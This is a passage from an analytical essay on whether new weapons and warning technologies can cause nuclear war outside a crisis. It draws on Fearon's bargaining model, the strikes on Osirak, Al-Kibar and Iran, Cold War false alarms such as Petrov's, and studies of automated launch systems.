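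The older record may not be a reliable guide, because almost all the wars in Reiter's study were between states that could not have destroyed each other within hours. The ability to do so potentially makes a first strike more valuable, but it also makes war more frightening. Nye argues that nuclear weapons give leaders a crystal ball in which they can see what escalation would do to their countries. The rulers of 1914 could not foresee this so clearly. Close calls, including false alarms, provide some further evidence, but judging how close each one came to war means assuming how leaders would have reacted, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

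The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence that the risk has been low. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, 77 years ago. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in each of those years, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been 46%. Even at 3.8% a year, it would have been about 5%.

By the same arithmetic, the record is only weak evidence about the effect of a particular technology. In the invented example that introduced the identity, the yearly chance of war was 0.59%, and a new weapon that doubled P(war given crisis) raised it to 1.09%. The chance of 77 peaceful years is about 63% at the lower figure and 43% at the higher. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely would be only about 60% confident in the lower one after 77 years without war.

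## Attacks made in peacetime to stop a rival's new weapon

States have several times bombed a rival's nuclear programme before it produced a weapon. These attacks are the closest historical cases to a war that technology caused without a political crisis. They are preventive, since the attacker usually faces no immediate danger but expects its rival to be stronger in a few years.

A rival's growing strength does not fully explain why a state attacks. If both sides can see the shift coming, and both would lose by fighting, they should be able to find a settlement they prefer to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fail to do so.

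### Why a coming weapon can rule out a settlement

Suppose D, a state whose power is about to decline, and R, a rising state, dispute a territory worth 1 a year to whoever holds it. D would win a war with probability 0.6. The winner would keep the whole territory for good, but the damage would take 0.1 a year from each side. War is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 a year to D and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 a year to R. Any division that gives D between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than fighting.

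Fearon shows that there is a range of settlements both states prefer to war whenever war is costly, provided that the states don't enjoy gambling and can divide whatever they are disputing.

Secrecy can keep two governments from finding such a deal. In 1904 Russian leaders underestimated Japan's army, and Japan could not have corrected them without revealing how it planned to win. Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise not to exploit strength it will have later.

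Suppose R will finish a new weapon in a year, and D's chance of winning a war will then fall from 0.6 to 0.2. From that point war would be worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 a year to R, so D could keep at most 0.3. R would willingly promise today to keep giving D 0.5, since that would leave R with 0.5 instead of the 0.3 it can expect from a war now. But next year R will be able to demand more, and no court or police force can hold it to its promise. D knows this, so it may prefer to fight now.

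Whether D attacks depends on how large the shift is, how harmful war is, and how much D cares about the future. D's present chance of winning is p, and it will fall by Δ. War reduces D's payoff by c each year and R's by k. The discount factor δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 received next year.

If D attacks now, it can expect p − c every year, which is worth (p − c)/(1 − δ) in total. If D waits, R can give it at most the whole territory this year, which is worth 1. From next year, R will insist on at least what it could get by fighting, which is 1 − (p − Δ) − k. That leaves D with at most p − Δ + k a year, so waiting is worth at most 1 + δ(p − Δ + k)/(1 − δ).

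D attacks if fighting is worth more than the best deal R can credibly offer. Multiplying both values by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the condition:

δΔ > (1 − δ)(1 − p) + c + δk

The left side is D's loss of power, discounted because it is a year away. On the right, (1 − δ)(1 − p) reflects the one year in which R could let D have everything, and c + δk reflects the damage that peace would avoid. If the states care about the future almost as much as the present, the condition reduces to Δ > c + k, so the shift in power must exceed the combined damage from war.

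This is a special case of a result for bargaining under shifting power that Powell (2006) derives in *War as a Commitment Problem*. In Fearon's own version, R makes all the demands and each side pays for the war only once, so it takes less to make D attack.

With δ = 0.9, p = 0.6, Δ = 0.4 and costs of 0.1 each, the left side is 0.36 and the right side is 0.04 + 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.23, so D attacks. If war would cost each side 0.5, the right side is 0.04 + 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.99, and D waits. A secure nuclear arsenal raises the cost of war in this way for the state that has to face it. The table treats each side separately:

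| Who has a secure arsenal | c | k | Value of attacking now | Most that waiting can be worth | What D does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 3.7 | Attacks |
| Both sides | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 7.3 | Waits |
| Only D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 7.3 | Waits |
| Only R | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.7 | Waits |

Peace holds here if either side has a secure arsenal. If R has one, D would lose too much by attacking. If D has one, war would be too damaging for R even after R gets the new weapon, so D can keep most of its share.

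D loses this protection if R's new weapon could destroy D's arsenal or intercept its missiles. In that case k falls back to 0.1, and D attacks if R does not yet have a secure arsenal of its own. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to a state that is about to gain a decisive lead in AI.

If R has a secure arsenal, D still waits in this example, even if the new weapon would reduce D's chance of winning to zero. The left side of the condition rises to 0.54, which is still below the 0.63 on the right. D has good reason to fear the weapon, but a full-scale attack would immediately cause the kind of disaster it wants to avoid. It would probably look for a more limited option, such as sabotage or a raid on the factory.

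#### Fear of the peace that would follow

A declining state may attack a rising rival even if it doesn't believe the rival will ever attack. Fearon stresses that the declining state fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger. A government might be confident that its neighbour would never use a nuclear weapon and still worry about what the neighbour could demand if it had one.

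The argument is simpler in one respect than the argument from surprise attack, because the model does not assume that either state misjudges the other's strength or motives, or that an outside chance of madness or accident starts the process. The two states must still have a dispute, but it need not have become a crisis.

Powell shows that fear of surprise attack has the same structure as fear of decline. A state that negotiates when it could have attacked gives its rival the chance to strike first. If striking first brings a large advantage, giving the rival that chance is a large and sudden shift in power.

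Kroenig argues that new technology endangers nuclear peace mainly by shifting the balance of power, a point he and Bharath Gopalaswamy had already made in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2018. His argument is about what a state would do with its new strength. In Fearon's model, the side that is about to lose its advantage starts the war before its rival gains that strength.

A rising state can sometimes prevent such an attack by limiting its own strength. Fearon notes that it may have good reason to give away some of the sources of its new power. A state with a nuclear programme, for example, could send enriched uranium abroad or admit inspectors. This works only if the rival can verify the limits.

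Historians disagree about how often fear of decline has caused wars. Fearon quotes A.J.P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But in more systematic counts, preventive and preemptive wars together make up at most a third of major wars since Napoleon. Taylor presumably included any war in which fear of decline played a part.

Fearon thinks that fear of Russia's growth made German leaders much more willing to risk war in 1914. But he does not think this fear caused the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

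### American debates about attacking first

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons. Its leaders knew that they would lose this monopoly, and with it an enormous amount of relative power, but they did not attack. The historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread in these years. Striking first went against a strong American ideal, so leaders who favoured it often expressed their support cryptically.

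The monopoly also gave the United States only a limited military advantage. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* lists 2 American warheads in 1945, 13 in 1947 and 170 in 1949. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior American military commanders, reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, as the historian Holloway recounts. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. So c was high even though the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons. By the time the United States had many more bombs, the Soviet Union had some too.

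Support for preventive war continued after the United States lost its nuclear monopoly. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly favoured starting a war to secure peace, and the government disowned his speech.

President Dwight Eisenhower considered a different motive, the cost of deterrence, in a private memo to his secretary of state in September 1953. He wrote that if the United States had to compete with the Soviet Union indefinitely, the cost might drive it to war or to some form of dictatorship, and it would then have to consider starting a war at the best moment it could choose. He did not act on this reasoning. In Powell's general version of it, a state may prefer one war to paying for ever for the forces that deter its rival, even if the balance of power is not changing. A new weapon could strengthen this motive by making deterrence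 more expensive.

American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964. In September 1964, a month before China's first test, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, recorded that they would rather let the test go ahead, but would look very closely at attacking the nuclear sites if fighting with China broke out for other reasons.

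The Chinese programme gave these officials a motive to attack, but they were unwilling to act on it unless a conflict had started for some other reason, much as the threshold view would predict. Both debates took place within standing rivalries that sometimes became crises, and the prospect of a rival's bomb did not lead to an attack in either case.

### Osirak and Al-Kibar

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Menachem Begin's government believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons for use against Israel. It also expected the reactor to start operating soon, and bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

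Iraq had never made peace with Israel after the 1948 war, but the two governments were not in an acute confrontation in 1981. Iraq was fighting Iran, which made it less able to retaliate.

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Al-Kibar in eastern Syria that it believed contained a reactor. The two countries were old enemies, but they had not been arguing over the site, because neither government had publicly mentioned it. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the raid for more than a decade. Syria denied having lost a reactor and did not retaliate.

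Peacetime attacks on a rival's weapons programme are the clearest cases of a future weapon leading to an attack without a crisis. Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann, writing for the political science site Good Authority, classify Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a "bolt from the blue". Nuclear programmes seem especially likely to provoke such attacks. Levy argues in *Preventive War* that a limited shift in power is most likely to provoke an attack if it crosses an important military threshold, of which the nuclear threshold is the clearest example.

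Neither raid started a war, however. An attacker loses less in a raid than in the all-or-nothing war in Fearon's model, and the raid delays the rival's weapon without settling the dispute. In the example, when neither side has a secure arsenal, D can keep at most 0.7 a year before the shift and 0.3 after it, so each year of delay is worth up to 0.4. If D lost 0.5 in total from a raid that delayed the weapon by three years, it would gain up to 1.2 from the delay, ignoring discounting. A state could therefore bomb a reactor because of a rivalry that it would never fight a full war over.

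A state that bombs a rival's weapons programme might also have to bomb it again. Levy notes that American leaders used popular fears of an Iraqi nuclear capability as a main justification for the wars of 1991 and 2003, so the raid on Osirak had not ended the suspicion.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear and military sites, saying that Iran was moving towards a nuclear weapon. Iran denied this. The United States joined in on 22 June with strikes on the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The fighting lasted twelve days in all.

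It is harder to argue that this attack came out of a calm period. Israel and Iran had attacked each other directly in April and October 2024. On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, found that Iran had breached its obligations to inspectors. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again on 15 June. A crisis was arguably under way, but much of it was about the nuclear programme. If so, the programme made a crisis more likely, as well as making war more likely once a crisis had begun, which is inconsistent with the threshold view.

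The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and fought until a ceasefire on 7 and 8 April. Iran International's *US and Israeli strikes hit Iran sites tied to nuclear weapon work* (2026) describes an analysis of satellite images by the Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank in Washington. The institute counted six to nine nuclear-related targets, of which four to seven had confirmed or possible links to building the weapon itself rather than enriching uranium for it. The enrichment plants were still badly damaged from 2025, and the institute had found no sign that Iran was rebuilding them or enriching uranium again.

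The choice of targets fits a preventive motive, but the war was about more than the nuclear programme. President Donald Trump also boasted of destroying Iran's navy, air force and leadership, according to The Indian Express' *US-Iran War News Live Updates*. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, an important oil route, and demanded that any settlement also end the fighting in Lebanon.

Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, who was mediating, announced that the United States and Iran had signed an agreement (The Journal, *US-Iran deal to take ‘immediate effect’ after both sides sign agreement*, 18 June 2026). Further attacks followed, but on 27 June an American official said the two countries had agreed to stop them and resume negotiations (Iran Herald, *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*).

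The 2026 war began eight months after the previous war between the same enemies, so it is poor evidence of how a weapons programme affects deterrence in a calm year. It better supports the view that one preventive attack can lead to another.

### Not knowing what a rival is building

In the model, D knows exactly when R's weapon will arrive, but real governments often don't know whether a rival is building one. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in weapons, although theories of preventive war usually assume that they come from economic growth. A state can choose not to invest, so if its rival could see every decision, the threat of attack would deter the state from building the weapon, and there would be no war.

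A state that can build a new weapon in secret may hope to finish it before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the weapon is being built. In a reply on the blog The Duck of Minerva, the political scientist David Lake said the key innovation in the model he was responding to was the delay between investing in a weapon and benefiting from it, during which the rival can still attack.

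A simplified example with invented numbers shows why secrecy matters. State R gains 40 if it completes a weapon, loses 5 by running the programme, and loses 60 if state D attacks. D loses 40 if R completes the weapon. D can prevent this by attacking, but it then loses 25, whether or not R has a programme. If D can detect every programme, R will not start one, because it would lose 5 on the programme and another 60 when D attacked, and D therefore has no reason to attack.

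Now suppose D detects only 20% of programmes. If D attacked only when it detected one, R could expect to gain 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 60 − 5 = 15 by building, so it would build. But if R was certain to build, D would attack even when it had detected nothing, and then R would do better not to build. In the only equilibrium, both sides are unpredictable. R builds about 68% of the time, and D attacks 75% of the time when it has detected nothing. In 37.5% of those attacks, R has no programme.

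If D lost only 10 by attacking, R would build about 29% of the time, but 75% of D's attacks without evidence would hit a state with no programme. Better strike weapons could therefore discourage secret programmes and still lead to more mistaken attacks.

Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States said Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, but investigators later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The invasion followed a months-long crisis over inspections, but American suspicion about weapons had done much to create that crisis. Politics also made the suspicion easier to believe, since Iraq had used chemical weapons, invaded Kuwait and run a secret nuclear programme before 1991.

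Preventive attacks can also add to the uncertainty that causes them. In a confidential report that The Indian Express described in June 2026, the IAEA said it had been unable to inspect the Iranian facilities damaged a year earlier. It could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was, or whether enrichment had stopped. The institute in Washington had seen no renewed enrichment, but satellite images cannot show what is in a tunnel. Min-Zadayi, a site east of Tehran that was attacked in 2026, had not been publicly known.

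The bombing probably set back Iran's ability to build a weapon, but it also made it harder for Iran to prove that it was not building one. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, this uncertainty makes another attack without firm evidence more likely. It also makes an agreement harder to reach, since a promise to give up the uranium means little if nobody can establish how much there is.

### How rare these attacks are

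In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when attackers targeted nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons, and he calls such attacks relatively rare. Very few came in peacetime, and many took place during wars that had started for other reasons, including the Second World War, the Iran-Iraq War and the Gulf War of 1991.

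The small number of these attacks could mean that states seldom have a strong enough motive to carry them out. It could also mean that the threat of attack works, because a government that expects its reactor to be bombed may never build it. The number of attacks alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on nuclear programs that governments carried out or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. They found little sign that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. States were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, if they had already fought the other state, if it was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests.

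These conditions describe a hostile relationship more than a type of weapon, which supports Kroenig's argument that it matters who acquires a technology. But an ongoing rivalry can meet all of them even when there is no political crisis.

The usual targets had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, which limits the finding about retaliation. No state is known to have bombed a nuclear-armed rival's nuclear programme in peacetime. The Soviet Union came close to considering it in 1969, when one of its diplomats asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. China had tested its first bomb five years earlier but had little ability to strike Moscow. The Soviet Union never carried out the attack, and a crisis was already under way, as Soviet and Chinese troops had been fighting on their border since March.

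The Israeli attacks on Osirak and Al-Kibar show that a weapon still in development can lead to an attack without a crisis when the attacker is much stronger than its target. They are weaker evidence about deterrence, because Iraq and Syria had little means to deter Israel. For two nuclear powers, the comparable danger is a new weapon that could cancel one side's ability to retaliate. The threatened state would have strong reasons to act before the weapon was ready, but it could usually protect itself by building more missiles or hiding them better, which would cost far less than a war. Russia and China have responded to American missile defences by developing new missiles, and neither has attacked the defences.

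## False alarms and accidents outside a crisis

The raids on Osirak and Al-Kibar were deliberate, but a nuclear war could also start without any government wanting one, if a warning system falsely reported an attack and leaders responded. Most accidents with nuclear weapons do not carry this danger. In 2007, for example, the US Air Force mistakenly moved nuclear-armed cruise missiles between two bases, a serious lapse that gave no other country a reason to attack. False alarms matter more than other accidents because an accident leads to war only if someone mistakes it for an attack.

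### The minutes available for a decision

A missile launched from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast far less. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by the US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the American system used that time. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch, and ground radars were expected to detect the missile itself within minutes. Because heat and radar echoes are different physical signals, each kind of sensor could check the other.

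NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, analysed most of the data under a mountain in Colorado and sent the results to three other command posts. Duty officers held a "missile display conference" about anything unusual. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, and crews began preparing aircraft to escape. A "missile attack conference" would have included the president, but nobody had called one by October 1980.

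The National Security Archive's essay *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), based on declassified papers, puts the president's time to order retaliation at three to seven minutes. On 3 October 1979, a radar misidentified a rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile off Oregon, and the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning. Odom later said he had wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

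Launch on warning means firing before the enemy's warheads arrive, on the evidence of sensors alone. It appeals to a state with vulnerable missiles, because an attacker can't destroy missiles that have already left their silos. It helps to deter a deliberate attack, but it leaves almost no time to check whether the warning is real, and nobody can recall a missile once it is launched. A state that waits for the first explosions avoids launching on a false alarm, but it needs weapons that will survive the attack.

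American planners adopted an option to launch under attack in the late 1970s. Bruce Blair, a nuclear analyst cited by the National Security Archive, thinks this weakened earlier safeguards, such as confirming that an attack was in progress. The Soviet Union relied more on absorbing an attack and then retaliating. According to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), the American and Russian presidents can still order retaliation before confirming an attack.

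### NORAD's alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at all four American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Test software that simulated such an attack had somehow entered the live warning system. The false data went out for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes from its first appearance to assess that no attack was under way (Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*).

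Missile crews went on heightened alert, bomber crews went to their aircraft and at least ten fighters took off (Union of Concerned Scientists, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president. Officers ended the alert after checking the raw satellite and radar data, which showed no missiles (PBS, *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*).

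Robert Gates, a former White House official who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles and then rang back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. He was a minute away from calling President Jimmy Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates these calls to 9 November, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. If the November date is right, Brzezinski was preparing for retaliation while officers in Colorado already thought the warning was very probably false, as they later told Senator Hart.

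The alarm of 3 June began at 2:26 a.m. A screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later a screen at the Pentagon showed submarine missiles. Hart and Goldwater report that officers at every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected no launches, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

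Investigators blamed a computer chip worth 46 cents. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the same form as an attack warning (Borning 1987). These messages had zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD left the equipment unchanged so it could find the fault, which recurred on 6 June. Some bomber crews started their engines again, but officers settled the matter without a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

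The superpowers were not in an acute confrontation on any of these dates, though relations were poor in November and worse by June, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The November alarm itself did some political damage. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The American reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable", which Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought gratuitously insulting. A technical fault had caused a quarrel between governments, whereas the threshold view expects the quarrel to come first. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, claims that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". That seems too strong a description of an exchange of sharp notes.

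Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States anywhere near nuclear war, and that starting the engines was a prudent way to protect the bombers. GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators are right that many steps separate a running engine from a nuclear attack, but a rival may see the preparations without knowing the reason for them. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and start a chain reaction, a Pentagon official could only hope that the Soviet system was as secure as the American one. Schelling had described this feedback between two sensitive warning systems in 1958.

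### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning satellite reported the launch of an American missile, and then of four more. The satellite had detected sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds, and the program that should have filtered out such signals had failed (RFE/RL). An alert went automatically to general staff headquarters. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, judged the report false in less than five minutes. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, this was largely a guess, though he knew that the system had flaws. He also thought that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles.

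Three weeks earlier the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner (Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016)). In 1990 a US intelligence advisory board concluded that American actions in 1983 might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" (The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015)). No acute confrontation was under way that night, but this alarm came closer than the others to happening during one.

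Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) say in *Out of the Loop*, a study of automated nuclear threats, that Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation if Petrov had reported an attack. That was possible, but Petrov had no power to launch anything, and the Soviet Union did not depend on firing before warheads landed. His superiors could have waited for the ground radars, which would have shown no missiles. Petrov removed a serious danger, but nobody can know whether other safeguards would have prevented a war if he had reported an attack.

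The alarm of 25 January 1995 came in a much calmer period. Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket off Norway, and on Russian radars it resembled the start of an American nuclear attack. President Boris Yeltsin said he had activated his mobile nuclear command system in response (Global Issues). Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alarm ended when they saw the rocket was not heading for Russia.

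An administrative mistake caused the 1995 false alarm. No equipment failed, since the rocket was real and the radars tracked it correctly. The incident is the clearest case of a false alarm reaching a head of state without a political crisis, though the evidence for how far the alarm went is largely Yeltsin's own statement.

### What an alarm should mean on a quiet day

As the earlier radar example showed, the same alarm should frighten leaders much more in a crisis than on a quiet day. Suppose a sensor detects a real attack 99% of the time and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If leaders think the chance of attack that day is one in a million, an alarm should raise their estimate to only about 0.1%. If a crisis has already raised their estimate to one in 1,000, the alarm should raise it to about 50%.

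The table adds a second sensor that is equally good and fails independently of the first.

| | First sensor's alarm alone | Second sensor also shows an attack | Second sensor shows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 0.1% | 50% | 0.001% |
| Crisis | 50% | 99.9% | 1% |

The middle column of percentages shows why independence matters so much. On a quiet day, a second, independent false alarm would be as persuasive as a first one in a crisis, but a second screen fed by the same faulty computer adds almost no evidence. In November 1979 four command posts showed the same attack because NORAD had sent all of them the same test data. The satellites and radars provided the independent check, and the last column shows how reassuring it should have been that they detected no attack, even in a crisis.

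This arithmetic supports the threshold view. The machine is the same in both rows, but a response that would be absurd on a quiet day becomes seriously tempting in a crisis. The officers seem to have reasoned in roughly this way. Hart and Goldwater count 78 conferences about possible threats in 1979 and another 69 in the first half of 1980, or nearly two a week. People who dismiss possible attacks that often will not assume that the next one is real.

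That habit could also lead officers to dismiss a real attack. The senators wondered whether the command posts would have coped if stray data had come just before genuine missiles. A more accurate sensor would reduce this problem by giving far fewer false alarms, but leaders would have more reason to believe each one. If the sensor in the example gave a false alarm only once in 100,000 days, an alarm on a quiet day would mean a 9% chance of attack.

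Technology can also affect leaders' initial estimate of the risk of attack. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz write that officials fed it selective data that confirmed their existing fears, and that its bias contributed to a scare in November 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness in response to a NATO exercise. A government that trusts such a program could treat a quiet day as a crisis, because the program makes fears that came from politics look like measurements.

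### Accidents that nobody foresaw

The example assumes that somebody knows how often the sensor fails and whether two sensors can fail together. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that people often can't know this, because the parts of a complex system can interact in ways its designers did not anticipate. He expected such systems to have occasional serious accidents however carefully people ran them. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

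The June alarms fit this theory well. NORAD sent the test messages as a safety measure, to make sure that a real warning would get through, and the faulty chip turned them into false reports of an attack. Trying to find the fault then caused a second alarm. Even afterwards the cause was not completely certain. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and warned him to expect another false alert from some other malfunction.

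The November alarm is weaker evidence for Perrow because it resulted more from a bad decision about a known risk than from a failure nobody could have imagined. NORAD had asked for a separate computer system for testing, but officials had refused for lack of money. They later spent $16 million on one.

Sagan argues more broadly, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that officials learn too little from such events. They blame a cheap chip or a person who loaded the wrong tape, and leave the design of the command system alone. The Soviet Union seems to have had a similar problem. Petrov's superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him over paperwork, and he said the alarm had embarrassed senior officers and scientists (RFE/RL).

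Sagan also argues that the American alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or more serious political tensions. The role of political tensions fits the threshold view, but an alarm during a missile test needs no crisis and is plausible. On 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the possible path of one prompted a threat assessment conference.

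NORAD told the senators that its computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year. If this happens three times a year, and sensors independently detect something possibly threatening 78 times a year, as in 1979, the two kinds of event would occur within ten minutes of each other roughly once every 110 years. Events that close together are assumed here to seem to confirm one another. Most of these coincidences would be harmless, since the two reports would have to describe a similar attack to be convincing. Of these assumptions, Perrow's theory gives most reason to doubt independence, because a single hidden cause could produce both reports.

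### Dead Hand and automatic retaliation

Outside a crisis, an officer who sees an alarm can doubt it because there is no apparent reason for an attack. A machine programmed to fire at every alarm removes that safeguard. If false alarms occurred on average once every 1,000 days, the machine would have about a 31% chance of launching by mistake in any given year, however friendly the two governments were.

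If two sensors had to agree and they failed independently, the yearly chance of a false alarm would fall to about 0.04%. But if one in a hundred of the first sensor's false alarms had a cause that also triggered the second, the chance would be about 0.4%. A fully automatic response is therefore the strongest example for the independent-cause view, because it could turn an ordinary fault into a nuclear attack without a crisis or a human decision.

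In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a less extreme system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee retaliation if an American attack killed the country's leaders. Once someone switched it on, radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If they detected any, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to officers in a protected bunker, who could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles.

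Sunlight on clouds could not have satisfied these conditions. Dead Hand waited for explosions, so it was not a form of launch on warning. It might even have made launching on warning less tempting, because a leader who is sure that retaliation will follow his own death can wait to see whether an alarm is real. But an accidental nuclear explosion that also cut communications might have looked like the attack Dead Hand was designed for. Blair was uneasy that the system left launch orders to so few people and relied so heavily on automation.

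Some American writers have proposed a similar system for the United States, arguing that faster and stealthier weapons leave too little time for a human response. Schwartz and Horowitz examine another reason a government might want one, which is that an opponent may find a threat easier to believe if a computer will carry it out whatever the consequences. They compare handing over the decision in this way to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

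Three survey experiments tested the idea, first on 800 members of the British public, then on about 1,060 more, and finally on 117 members of the UK Parliament. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the basic version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In other versions, he threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon, either by his own decision or through an artificial intelligence system that would launch automatically.

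In the first experiment, respondents put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat about 12 percentage points higher when the launch was automatic than when Putin would decide, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. Twenty per cent strongly opposed defying the automatic threat, compared with 11 per cent for the other nuclear threat. In the second experiment, which used less dramatic wording, respondents still found the automatic threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to defy it was not statistically significant.

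The politicians, by contrast, thought Russia about equally likely to use nuclear weapons in either case (39% for both after rounding) and saw no significant difference in the risk of accidents. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automatic threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public.

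These experiments measure what people believe about automated systems, so they can't show how often such a system would fail, and their scenario is a severe crisis. They are still relevant to calm years because they point to a political motive for building a system that could be dangerous at any time. A government might automate its launch procedures to win a confrontation and leave the automation on afterwards, when the threat no longer serves a purpose but the sensors can still fail. The motive looks modest, given the mixed results among politicians, and China, France, Britain and the United States have committed to limiting AI and automation in nuclear command.

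Keeping a person in charge is only a partial safeguard, because people may stop questioning a machine that is usually right, a tendency researchers call automation bias. An officer in Petrov's position with a better system, perhaps one that used AI to interpret the data, might have less reason to trust a gut feeling that an alarm was false. If he had only two minutes and a checklist, his approval might add little to the system's assessment.

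### Safety or luck?

None of these alarms led to war, but this is weak evidence that the safeguards work, just as the decades without nuclear war are weak evidence that the risk is low. If each of the five alarms of November 1979, 3 and 6 June 1980, 1983 and 1995 had the same independent chance of causing a war, that chance could have been as high as 45% and there would still have been a 5% probability of getting through all of them. Counting the 147 American conferences about possible threats instead lowers that upper limit from 45% to 2%. How reassuring the record is therefore depends on what counts as an alarm, and many of the 147 were probably never dangerous.

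More alarms may come to light. The public did not learn of the incident of 28 May 1980, a minor precursor of the June alarms, for about three decades. Such discoveries don't by themselves mean that the yearly risk of war was higher than people thought, because the number of years without a nuclear war stays the same. If there were twice as many alarms as historians knew about, and all of them were harmless, then each was probably less dangerous than historians had thought.

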